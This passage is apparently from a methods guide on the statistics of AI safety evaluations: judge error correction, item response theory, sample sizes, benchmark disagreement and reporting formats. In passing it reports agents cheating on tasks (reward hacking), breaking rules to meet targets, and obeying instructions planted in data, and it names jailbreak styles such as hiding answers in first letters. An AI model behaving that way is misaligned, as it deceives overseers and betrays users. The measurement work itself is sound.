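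The study also shows how the choice of comparison affects significance. Contreras found significant variation among the 20 models overall, but no pair differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, even though average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. The analysis treated each model's ten area scores as repeated measurements, so the large differences between areas counted as noise. Because all the models answered the same prompts, an analysis can subtract the difficulty of each area first. Based on Contreras's published figures, this would raise the F statistic, which compares variation between models with the remaining noise, from 1.68 to about 6.4. Average scores more than about 21 points apart would then differ significantly, including those of the highest and lowest models.

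In the invented data, comparing the model with its predecessors changes which subdomain stands out. Earlier models' results predicted failure rates of 25% for A, 12% for F and 15% for J. If those were the true rates, the chance of seeing at least as many failures as the model had would be 47% for A, 8% for F and 14% for J. F therefore has the strongest evidence of a weakness that earlier models didn't share. A developer looking for something that went wrong in this model's training should start with F, but a release decision based on a fixed limit should rely on the model's failure rates, not on this comparison.

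### Item response theory

Item response theory, or IRT, extends this comparison to individual items. Exam designers developed it to separate how good a candidate is from how hard the questions are. The most common version for AI tests gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty and a discrimination:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. With a discrimination of 1, the chance is 88% if the model's ability is two units above the difficulty and 12% if it is two units below. With a discrimination of 2, those chances become 98% and 2%, so the item separates strong and weak models more sharply. Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of which models passed which items. An evaluator can then predict how often a model of a given ability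 should fail subdomain A's items and compare that prediction with the actual result.

The largest application to safety so far is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), a study by independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute. They ran 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. For the 134 models with complete scores, they then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between many measurements.

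One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three:

- **Refusal strictness** covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a benchmark of harmful requests in unusual literary styles. It also covers OR-Bench-Hard in reverse, because that benchmark rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests.
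- **Contextual harm** covers AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and a health benchmark.

The first factor is the best supported. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so a model that looks weak on one will usually look weak on the other. The two results are therefore not independent evidence of a specific problem. Both also correlated strongly and negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, so a poor score on either may mean only that the model refuses fewer requests of all kinds.

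The third factor is more doubtful. One of the statistical checks supported only two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two and three. AdvBench and the health benchmark were the only two benchmarks graded by searching responses for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the grading method.

IRT can also help find models that behave unusually in one category. In one experiment, researchers instructed models to be as cautious as possible, but only in the harm category where they had been weakest. A statistic that measures how unlikely a pattern of passes and failures is, given the model's ability, flagged 90% of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 10%. The test used 196 items, far more than most subdomains have. The instruction also made the models unusually safe in one category, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would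 detect a model that is unusually dangerous in one.

Whether an item's result looks unusual depends on which measure of ability the analysis uses. When Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal overall ability on HarmBench, 13 of 398 items showed a significant difference between the developers. When they instead matched models separately on direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, only one item still differed. Most of the apparent differences may therefore have come from combining unlike items in one score. But the narrower abilities are estimated partly from the items being tested, so matching on them can also hide real differences between developers.

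These estimates need results from many models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues ran simulations under 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026). They found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when the set of models is small or unevenly spread. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw regression to the mean here too. They picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half of their models, but those items kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. Adding priors to the analysis, which shrinks extreme values, raised this to 68%.

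### Could noise explain why agent benchmarks disagree?

Chat models that do badly on one set of harmful requests tend to do badly on others, but Li and colleagues found no such pattern for agents. They compared the rankings of twelve models on four benchmarks using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings agree. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), lower than the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would give on average.

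Two of the four benchmarks had only 50 cases per model, so sampling error could hide real agreement. The last column in the table gives an estimate of each benchmark's reliability, calculated from the published failure rates. The estimates exclude Grok 4.20 because its extreme results would dominate the calculation.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Cases per model | Unsafe results across the eleven models | Estimated reliability |
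|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Carrying out harmful tasks | 50 | 4% to 74% | 0.4 |
| AgentDojo | Obeying instructions planted in data | 250 | 40% to 100% | 0.99 |
| InjecAgent | Obeying instructions planted in data | 50 | 0% to 2% | None |
| ODCV-Bench | Breaking rules to meet a target | 78 to 80 | 12% to 67% | 0.7 |

InjecAgent adds almost nothing to the comparison because ten of the eleven models tied at zero. AgentHarm's order is also mostly noise apart from Grok, since the other ten models failed between 4% and 20% of cases. But noise doesn't seem to explain all of the disagreement between benchmarks. A rough calculation suggests that if the models had the same true order on every benchmark, sampling error this large would reduce W from 1 to about 0.5, well above the observed 0.10.

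The clearest disagreement is between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, the two most reliable benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the planted instructions in every AgentDojo case but had the lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench, while Grok was the safest on AgentDojo and the worst on ODCV-Bench. Across all twelve models, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.53. This wasn't significant after correction for six comparisons, so it doesn't establish that making a model safer on one benchmark makes it less safe on the other. But sampling error pulls correlations toward zero, and would be very unlikely to turn a strong positive correlation into one this negative.

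Rankings within AgentDojo were much more consistent. It has separate settings such as banking, travel and Slack messages, with 50 cases in each. Rankings in the four settings with enough models had correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, so 50 cases can be enough to rank models when their true rates differ widely. The agreement also means that a model's poor result in banking more likely reflects a general vulnerability to planted instructions than a problem specific to banking.

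## Grading errors, unrepresentative items and doubtful categories

An apparent weakness can reappear in a retest on fresh items even if it isn't real. If a judge marks some safe responses as failures, it will do the same on the new items, and a larger sample will only estimate the wrong failure rate more precisely. Pooling doesn't help, because it pulls each subdomain's estimate toward an average that contains the same mistakes. Items that don't resemble the requests they are meant to represent cause a similar problem.

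### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge that gives pass/fail verdicts. The false alarm rate is the share of safe responses that it marks as failures, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe responses that it passes. Together they determine what an evaluator will see on average:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose a model fails 2% of the items in a subdomain, and the judge misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of passes. The observed rate is 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%, so almost three quarters of the recorded failures are false alarms. With 1,000 items, the 95% interval would run from about 5% to 8% and exclude the true rate.

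Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). With the same error rates, it lowers the overall failure rate in the invented data from 10% to 5.9%, so about 13 of the 28 failures would be false alarms. Subdomains K and L fall from 5% to zero, since this judge would produce two false alarms from forty safe responses. J falls only from 22.5% to 20.6%. For B, D and H, the formula gives −5.9%, which an evaluator would report as zero.

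A false alarm rate of 5% is a mild assumption. *AICompanionBench* (2026) reports rates from 3% to 90% for 20 judge models on harmless conversations with AI companions. The judge ensemble chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones, so a model that never failed would appear to fail more than a third of the time. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. The classifier built for HarmBench caught 97% of the harmful responses, but its published figures imply a false alarm rate of about 16%. The other three judges, all general-purpose models, missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful responses.

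*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to test judges on responses to jailbreaks and found that the judges did little better than chance. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, so this result describes accuracy on hard cases, not on a whole test. On some behaviours the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong, so adding more judges would not reliably fix such errors.

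### Judge accuracy differs between subdomains

If a judge had the same error rates in every subdomain, its mistakes would shrink the differences between subdomains but leave their expected order unchanged. In practice, error rates can vary widely. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven judges with reference labels on Chinese safety questions. Other AI models supplied most of the labels, and experts checked a sample. PolyGuard disagreed with the labels on 32% of responses about unethical content and 95% of those about violence and terrorism. These were plain requests, which the tested models answered unsafely less than 4% of the time, so nearly all the disagreements must have been false alarms. An evaluator who relied on PolyGuard would conclude that violence was by far the greater weakness. The other six judges' disagreement rates varied much less across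 categories.

Smaller differences matter too. Suppose two subdomains both have a true failure rate of 5%, and a judge misses 10% of failures in each. If its false alarm rate is 2% in one and 20% in the other, the observed rates will be 6.4% and 23.5%, a gap about as large as the one between K and J. Correcting both with the average false alarm rate of 11% widens this false gap from 17 points to 22, because the formula subtracts the same amount from each rate and then divides by 0.79.

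Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when one correction was used for two AI models. In one case, the corrected results indicated with high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. Fiedler also shows that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. For one judge grading one model, the denominator was 0.40 on maths questions but only 0.09 on biology, and dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error more than tenfold.

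Measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each subdomain takes many human labels. Suppose people check forty responses in a subdomain with a true failure rate of 5%. They will find about 38 safe responses and two unsafe ones. If the judge wrongly flags two of the 38, Wilson's interval for its false alarm rate is 1.5% to 17%. If it catches both unsafe responses, the interval for its miss rate is 0% to 66%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports judge errors by harm domain with intervals of this kind, but it divides only 600 labelled responses among the domains and calls the results preliminary.

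The corrected failure rate inherits this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

variance = [V(observed) + (1 − true rate)² × V(false alarm) + (true rate)² × V(miss)] / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)²

where each V is the sampling variance of that estimated rate. If the 5% false alarm rate came from forty safe responses, K's standard error would rise from 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points. The miss rate hardly matters to this calculation when failures are rare, because the formula multiplies its variance by the square of a small number. Human labels are therefore most useful on safe responses.

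Forty labels in each of twelve subdomains would total 480, more than the 280 responses in the whole invented test. People could instead grade all 280, or at least the 28 that the judge flagged. Checking the flagged responses removes the false alarms but not the misses among the other 252. For larger tests, prediction-powered inference can correct for the judge's errors using a random sample of human grades from each subdomain.

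### Twelve wordings of one judge's instructions

A judge's error rates also depend on its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same responses under 12 prompts that were worded differently but all defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour. Some prompts had the judge assess each claim separately, others had it give one overall verdict, and some began by describing it as an experienced safety evaluator.

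DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. The average range across the six models was 13.4 points. Most of that variation came from superficial rewording, since prompts with the same structure and framing still produced an average range of 10.8 points.

| HarmBench category | Requests | Average failure rate | Swing across 12 prompts |
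|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

Copyright has by far the largest swing in the table, probably because people can reasonably disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. Under the strictest wording, its failure rate was at least 39.6%, more than twice the highest rate possible for cybercrime. Under the most lenient wording, it was probably below cybercrime's, judging by the overall rates. The choice of wording therefore probably determined which category looked worst. Some smaller swings, such as the one for illegal activities, are also large relative to the category's failure rates.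 Harassment seems stable only because the judge found almost no failures there.

Rankings of the six models were fairly stable, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.89, where 1 means identical order. To see which pairs changed places, Zhang resampled the requests 1,000 times and counted a pair as reversed if even one of the 12 prompts ordered it differently from the others, which makes the measure sensitive. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed in 83.6% of the resamples. Four of the 15 pairs reversed in more than half of the resamples, and eight reversed in at most 1%. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which wording is most accurate.

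### Items that nobody drew at random

Even a perfect judge can't make up for a biased choice of items. Kawano and colleagues show this with PRISM, where the average rating of every group of responses is known. They drew samples in which responses that participants had preferred were about half as likely to appear as the rest. This bias is modest, with a correlation of about 0.03 between a response's rating and its inclusion. As the samples grew, the error in the estimated averages stayed about the same, but the 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so their coverage fell well below 95%.

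Prediction-powered inference doesn't correct this bias, because it estimates the judge's average error from the same biased sample. PRISM's AI judge scored the preferred responses only about 5 points higher than the others, far less than the gap in the participants' own ratings, so its scores barely reflected the differences in quality that had biased the sample.

Suppose, similarly, that a model's true failure rate on safety prompts is 10%, but writers are twice as likely to include a prompt the model fails as one it handles safely. The raw rate will then average 18%, however many items they write. Wilson's 95% interval will contain the true rate 73% of the time with 10 items, 55% with 40 and 7% with 200.

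Adversarial testers deliberately keep prompts that made an earlier model fail. These prompts are useful for finding failures, but their results overstate the failure rate on ordinary requests if the new model has similar weaknesses. They can also understate it if the developer has since trained the model on those prompts or close copies.

Comparisons between subdomains are least reliable when the writers of each subdomain's items worked differently. Yang and colleagues rewrote their questions using 21 kinds of attack, and the share of unsafe responses ranged from 6% for an attack that forbids refusals to 91% for one that hides the answer in the first letters of lines. Across the seven harm categories, each tested with a mix of attacks, the share ranged only from 18% to 24%. The attacks did not all use the same questions, but the differences between them are large enough to suggest that a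 subdomain with a few more hidden-letter puzzles than the others could easily rank worst.

An evaluator with a large item bank can draw from it at random, which makes the sample represent the bank. But Kawano and colleagues point out that the graded results alone can't show whether the bank represents all requests of the kind it is meant to cover. Some failures may be missing from the bank altogether. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed test only predefined, known risks.

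### Categories that overlap, merge or split

A ranking of subdomains also depends on where the designers drew the boundaries. A request for a forged prescription could belong under fraud or under drugs. Suppose one of the three items the model failed in subdomain A fits equally well in C. Moving it would change A from 3/10 to 2/9, or 22.2%, and C from 1/10 to 2/11, or 18.2%. A would drop from first place to third, behind F and J, even though no response had changed. Counting the item in both subdomains avoids having to choose, but then their results are no longer independent.

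Combining or splitting subdomains can change which one looks worst. If the designers had combined A with B, the combined rate would be 3/20, or 15%, well below F and J, and would hide A's high rate. If they had split J's forty items into two sets of twenty, one set might have had the highest rate in the test. Even a random split would give one of the sets a raw rate of at least 30%, as high as A's, about 45% of the time. Anyone who redraws the boundaries after seeing the results can therefore produce an apparent weakness that is due only to chance.

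In Yang and colleagues' results, the category "Other" had the highest average failure rate of the seven, and the highest average disagreement between judges and reference labels on the rewritten questions. Its high failure rate gives developers little to act on, because a leftover category doesn't describe any particular weakness. Category rankings also depend on how failure is defined. Illegal activities had the lowest rate of unsafe responses but the highest rate of responses that gave practically useful help with harm.

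### When the labels fail an audit

Some tests measure whether a model recognises danger, so each item is labelled safe or unsafe. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited six such benchmarks, which pair images with requests. In one of them, MSSBench chat, they correctly predicted 82.3% of the labels just by calling any image with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe. Only one of seven commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, clearly beat this rule. The image sizes differ because the safe images came from a standard photograph collection and the unsafe ones from web searches.

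A high score on MSSBench chat therefore doesn't prove that a model understands danger, although the models may not have used the shortcut. When Barrios and Barrios gave all the images the same dimensions, the two open models that had best separated safe from unsafe scenes did almost as well as before. They also released a corrected set of 88 pairs on which the size rule does no better than chance. On that set, Qwen3.8-Flash rose from fifth to second among the commercial models and Muse Spark 1.3 fell from second to fourth. The gap between the two is small enough to be due to chance.

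In HoliSafe, the best model could usually tell safe cases from unsafe ones by reading the request without seeing the image, so a low failure rate is weak evidence of good visual judgment. Barrios and Barrios also examined a combination of MOSSBench and SIUO and found that 13 of 14 models rated SIUO's unsafe items as less dangerous than MOSSBench's. The failure rate of a subdomain that mixed the two would depend partly on how many items came from each.

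## Choosing the number of items and reporting the results

Adding test items reduces sampling error, though it can't correct a faulty judge or a biased choice of prompts. An evaluator can calculate in advance how many items a subdomain needs, and the number is usually far more than ten or twenty. Most evaluators can't provide that many for every subdomain, so they also have to decide which subdomains to prioritize and how to report the others without misleading anyone.

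### Items needed for a given precision

Solving the textbook margin of error for the number of items gives

items = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

where p is a guess at the failure rate. For a rate of 10% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 items. The textbook formula is unreliable for small samples but good enough for planning at this size. Wilson's interval for a rate of 10% from 138 items is 6% to 16%.

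| Expected failure rate | Items for ±10 points | Items for ±5 points | Items for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 138 | 864 |
| 20% | 61 | 246 | 1,537 |
| 30% | 81 | 323 | 2,017 |

Twelve subdomains of 138 items each make 1,656 items, almost six times as many as the invented test has. The 44 categories of SORRY-Bench would need about 6,100 items, but they have 440 in total. These figures assume independent items. If the items were four versions each of a smaller set of tasks, with the design effect of 3.2 calculated earlier for AgentHarm, each subdomain would need about 440 items.

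Pooling only slightly reduces the number of items needed. With the prior strength fitted to the invented data (M = 17.5), it lowers the average squared error as much as 17 or 18 extra items per subdomain would. That is a large gain for a subdomain with ten items but a small one for a subdomain with 138.

For the most serious harms, the acceptable failure rate is close to zero, so a margin of 5 percentage points is too wide to be useful. The evaluator needs enough items to rule out a rate above some limit. The table gives the number of items required for a one-sided 95% upper bound at that limit.

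| Failure rate to rule out | Items if none fail | Items if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A plan that allows no failures can reject a good model. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 299 items. With 473 items and one failure allowed, the chance of rejecting this model falls to 8%. The evaluator has to choose between these plans before the test, because adding items only after a failure would raise the chance of approving an unsafe model.

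Comparing two models takes even more items. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when developers call a model "safer than its predecessor", they mean that it scored better on a set of tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5% in one subdomain, an evaluator would need about 430 items for each model if the two models were tested on different items. If both were tested on the same items, about 160 would be enough, provided the new model passed half of the items the old one failed and failed none that the old one passed.

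### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator has 600 items to divide among twelve subdomains. One subdomain receives 45% of users' risky requests, and the other eleven receive 5% each. Two of those eleven involve harms that could kill many people. The evaluator could give every subdomain 50 items, divide the items in proportion to requests, or give each of the two severe subdomains five times as many items as each of the others. The margins below assume a failure rate of 10% in every subdomain.

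| Invented example | Equal | Proportional to requests | Weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the busiest subdomain | 50 | 270 | 30 |
| Items in each severe subdomain | 50 | 30 | 150 |
| Items in each of the other nine | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Margin for the busiest subdomain | ±8.3 points | ±3.6 points | ±10.7 points |
| Margin for a severe subdomain | ±8.3 points | ±10.7 points | ±4.8 points |
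| Margin for the failure rate over all requests | ±4.0 points | ±2.4 points | ±5.1 points |
| Upper bound if a severe subdomain has no failures | 5.8% | 9.5% | 2.0% |

Proportional allocation gives the most precise estimate of the model's failure rate over all requests, but it leaves the rare and severe subdomains with the fewest items. Equal allocation suits a test meant mainly to compare subdomains. Weighting by risk makes more sense for a release decision, because a 5% failure rate may be tolerable for mild insults but not for help with a biological weapon.

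Unequal allocation also changes how the overall failure rate should be calculated. Under the risk-weighted plan, half of the items come from two subdomains that receive a tenth of the requests, so dividing all failures by all items would give those two far too much weight. The evaluator should instead multiply each subdomain's failure rate by its share of requests and add the results.

### A second round for flagged subdomains

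Nobody knows which subdomains need more items until the first results are in. A two-stage plan divides half of the budget among all subdomains, then uses the other half on those that look dangerous in the first results.

The 280 items of the invented test could be the first half of a larger test. For subdomains A, F and J, the probability that the true failure rate is over 15% was well above 0.2, so the evaluator would write another 280 items for those three and bring each to about 117. A subdomain with a true failure rate of 20% would then have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the evaluator instead spread the new items evenly over all twelve subdomains, A would have 33 items and a margin of 14 points at the same failure rate.

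Unflagged subdomains get less precise estimates than they would under the even plan. B would stay at ten items with an upper bound of 26%, whereas 23 more passes under the even plan would have lowered the bound to 9%. The rule will also miss some dangerous subdomains. With ten items, it flags a subdomain that has at least two failures, so it would miss 38% of subdomains whose true failure rate is 20%. With twenty items and a threshold of three failures, it would miss 21% of them. A first round of ten items per subdomain is therefore too small to rely on, and the evaluator could reserve some second-round items for severe subdomains regardless of their first-round results.

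Adding items only to flagged subdomains also biases the raw rates. Among ten-item subdomains with a true failure rate of 10%, the flagged ones average 23% in the first round and the unflagged ones average 5%. After 107 new items, a flagged subdomain's combined rate is on average only about one percentage point too high. Unflagged subdomains get no new items, so their average stays too low. Publishing the two rounds separately lets readers see this bias.

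### Choosing items adaptively

Another way to save items is to give each model the ones that reveal most about it. Spagliardi and colleagues tested this on six safety benchmarks using item response theory. After each response, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and then picks the unused item with the most information:

information = discrimination² × P(pass) × P(fail)

An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it. At that point, an item with a discrimination of 2 is as informative as four items with a discrimination of 1. The method skips items that the model will almost certainly pass, because they provide little information.

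On AIR-Bench 2024, six items chosen by the method from the full 5,694 ranked ten new models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. Wherever the method achieved a correlation of 0.9, it used between 80% and 99.9% fewer items than the full benchmark.

Part of the saving is possible because ranking models takes little information. Thirty-eight random items from AIR-Bench did almost as well as 38 chosen ones (0.93 against 0.94). On HarmBench, random selection did as well as the adaptive method. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.9 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method was still below that at 3,000. The adaptive method also depends on earlier results from many models, 72 in the case of AIR-Bench, so Spagliardi and colleagues recommend it mainly for benchmarks that evaluators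 will use repeatedly.

None of this shortens a test of subdomains as much. AIR-Bench has 314 specific categories, so six items leave at least 308 of them untested. The failure rate on the chosen items is also misleading, because the method searches for prompts that the model has an even chance of failing. A model that fails 10% of the whole bank could fail about half of the items it receives. A method built for ranking also discards items that every model fails, because they don't help order the models, even though they may reveal a shared weakness.

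Using a single ability score also assumes that a model safer on one kind of harm is safer on the rest. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be one trait and that performance often varies between categories such as violence, self-harm and deception.

Giving each category its own scale solves part of this problem. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) do this for four categories, including refusing harmful requests, in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. They ran each item 40 times on each of nine reference models and kept the items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. If a new model is too strong or too weak for those items, a search program combines requests with techniques such as role-play until it finds prompts that the model passes about half the time.

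The result is an ability score, not a failure rate. Zero on each scale is the average ability of the nine reference models, so a model that scores zero in two categories is average in both, even if every model fails far more often in one of them. An evaluator could convert an ability score into a failure rate by averaging the model's predicted chance of failure over every item in the subdomain's bank. Small area estimation could then use this predicted rate as auxiliary information, alongside a direct estimate from a random sample of the subdomain's items.

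### A table for reporting subdomains

A reader needs the counts, the uncertainty and the methods together. The table shows a suitable format for three of the invented subdomains.

| Subdomain (invented data) | Failures / items | Raw rate (95% interval) | Shrunken rate (95% interval) | Probability that the true rate exceeds 15% | Method and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/10 | 30% (11% to 60%) | 17.3% (6% to 33%) | 0.58 | Wilson; beta-binomial, M = 17.5; AI judge |
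| B | 0/10 | 0% (0% to 28%) | 6.4% (1% to 18%) | 0.05 | Same |
| J | 9/40 | 22.5% (12% to 38%) | 18.7% (10% to 30%) | 0.75 | Same |

**Failures and items.** These let anyone recalculate everything else. The second number should count distinct items, with any rewordings or repeated runs listed separately.

The **raw rate and interval** column depends only on the subdomain's own results. The evaluator should also state what the interval covers. The intervals here are for what NIST's 2026 guidance calls generalized performance, not for performance on these exact items.

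The gap between the shrunken rate and the raw rate shows how much the other subdomains influenced the estimate. The gap is 13 points for A and 4 for J. The table should have a note below it that the intervals for the shrunken rates are calculated as if M were known.

The **probability of exceeding the threshold** is the most useful column for a decision, provided the evaluator set the threshold before the test, but it depends heavily on the prior. With a uniform prior and no pooling, the probabilities would be 0.93 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.92 for J. A and J would look equally worrying, and B would be close to a cut-off of 0.2.

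The **Method and judge** column should name the statistical model and its settings. It should also give the judge's version, its full instructions, its error rates in a human check, and the number of responses checked. The full instructions are needed because their wording alone can change a failure rate substantially. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for grant applicants, similarly asks evaluators to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail. If every subdomain has the same judge and method, a note under the table can replace the column.

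### When to withhold a rate

Some results are too uncertain to report as a percentage. The US National Center for Health Statistics decides which health survey percentages to publish using fixed rules based on the sample size and the width of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*).

| Result | Decision |
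|---|---|
| Sample or effective sample below 30 | Withhold |
| Interval at least 30 points wide | Withhold |
| Interval between 5 and 30 points wide, and more than 1.3 times the rate itself | Withhold |
| Interval between 5 and 30 points wide, and at most 1.3 times the rate | Publish |
| Interval at most 5 points wide | Publish |
| No events, but other rules met | An official decides |

The rules use both absolute and relative width because neither alone works for all rates. According to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Reliability of Estimates*, a limit on relative width is too strict for very small percentages and too lenient for very large ones.

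Under these rules, an evaluator could publish only one of the twelve invented rates. Eight subdomains fail because they have fewer than 30 items. Of the four with 40 items, J passes because its interval is 28 points wide, or 1.23 times its rate. I, K and L fail because their intervals are between 2.5 and 3.3 times their rates. An evaluator using JailbreakBench, which has ten items per category, could publish no category rates. AgentHarm's 40 items per category might also be too few, since the effective sample could be as low as the 12 estimated earlier.

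The rule on relative width is harder to meet for safer subdomains. Ten failures in 100 items just meet it, but five do not. A subdomain with no failures needs 72 items before its interval narrows to 5 percentage points.

Copying these rules exactly would be a mistake for safety tests. Parker and colleagues designed them partly for large reports that have no room for intervals, where a bare percentage could mislead. A safety report has room for them, and withholding A's result entirely would hide three failures that a developer should investigate. A better rule is to omit the percentage when a subdomain has fewer than 30 effective items, but always print the failures, the items and the interval. The standard already allows analysts to publish an unreliable figure if they assess it individually, justify including it and add a warning.

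A report that omits a rate should also explain why. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Health, United States* replaces each unreliable estimate with an asterisk. Parker and colleagues require a footnote giving the reason. This footnote is even more important in a safety report, because some readers could take a blank cell to mean that the model had no failures.

### Merging subdomains and declining to rank them

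The health agency advises dealing with small samples by merging subgroups, such as neighbouring age groups, or by combining several rounds of a survey. An AI evaluator can merge related categories of harm, or combine several sets of items if they all tested the same version of the model.

Merging is reasonable when a developer would respond to failures in both subdomains in the same way and neither is severe enough to need its own limit. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results. Even after merging, the estimate can be too imprecise to report. Together, A, B, C and D have 4 failures in 40 items. That meets the minimum sample size, but the interval runs from 3% to 24%, a width about twice the 10% rate, so the health agency would still withhold the figure. The merged rate would also hide that three of the four failures came from A. Writing 20 more items for A would be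 more useful than merging.

A ranking needs stronger evidence than a rate, because it orders every pair of subdomains. An evaluator can publish numbered ranks where the simultaneous confidence sets for ranks separate the subdomains. In the invented data, every set runs from rank 1 to rank 12, so the evaluator should list the subdomains alphabetically, with a grade of concern for each, instead of ranking them.

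### What evaluators publish in late 2026

Official advice now favours fuller reports. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is part of a series by an international network of government evaluators. It calls good reporting necessary for informed decisions and oversight, and asks evaluators to share enough for others to understand and trust the results. Care also matters in practice because, according to Anthropic's November guidance, safety tests inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy and with which safeguards.

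Public trackers give more detail about categories than about uncertainty. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, covers 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas and has 78 reports on individual models. Its front page gives rates to one decimal place, without uncertainty intervals. It lists a 1.4% chance that a single attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse, and a 2.3% chance for GPT-6.2 Sol. A gap of that size would be statistically significant only with about 1,700 or more independent attempts on each model.

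A large number of attempts can also make a failure rate look more precise than it is. Gray Swan reports 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts across its public competitions. The margin of error would be negligible if the attempts were independent, but they came from 4,508 people, many of whom presumably tried variations of the same attack.

Gray Swan's reward hacking test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Astra's rate is 0.8%. An agent would get that score if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, and replacing that one scenario could reduce the score to zero. Even if an agent never cheated in any of the 25, the data would be compatible with cheating in up to 11% of similar scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its items private so that they stay out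 of training data, which is sensible, but readers therefore can't check for near-duplicates. Reporting the number of distinct items beside each rate would help without revealing the items.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis instead leads with one score, its Safety Index. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes how the index combines five evaluations of harms such as offensive hacking, self-harm and child safety. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Including harmless requests prevents a model from getting the top score by refusing everything, but models with different failure rates can get the same score. If refusals had two thirds of the weight (an invented figure), a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90. A model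 with 90% on both would also score 90, although it would fail to refuse twice as many harmful requests. A buyer worried about one kind of harm needs the separate rates and their counts.

Grades avoid false precision, but they need an explanation of what they measure. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the first version of the AILuminate industry benchmark, grades systems partly by comparison with other available models. It warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, errors by the judge and variation in a system's answers to the same prompt. Because this general warning applies equally to every grade, readers can't tell from it which grades would change with one more failure. A count and an interval beside each grade would show them.
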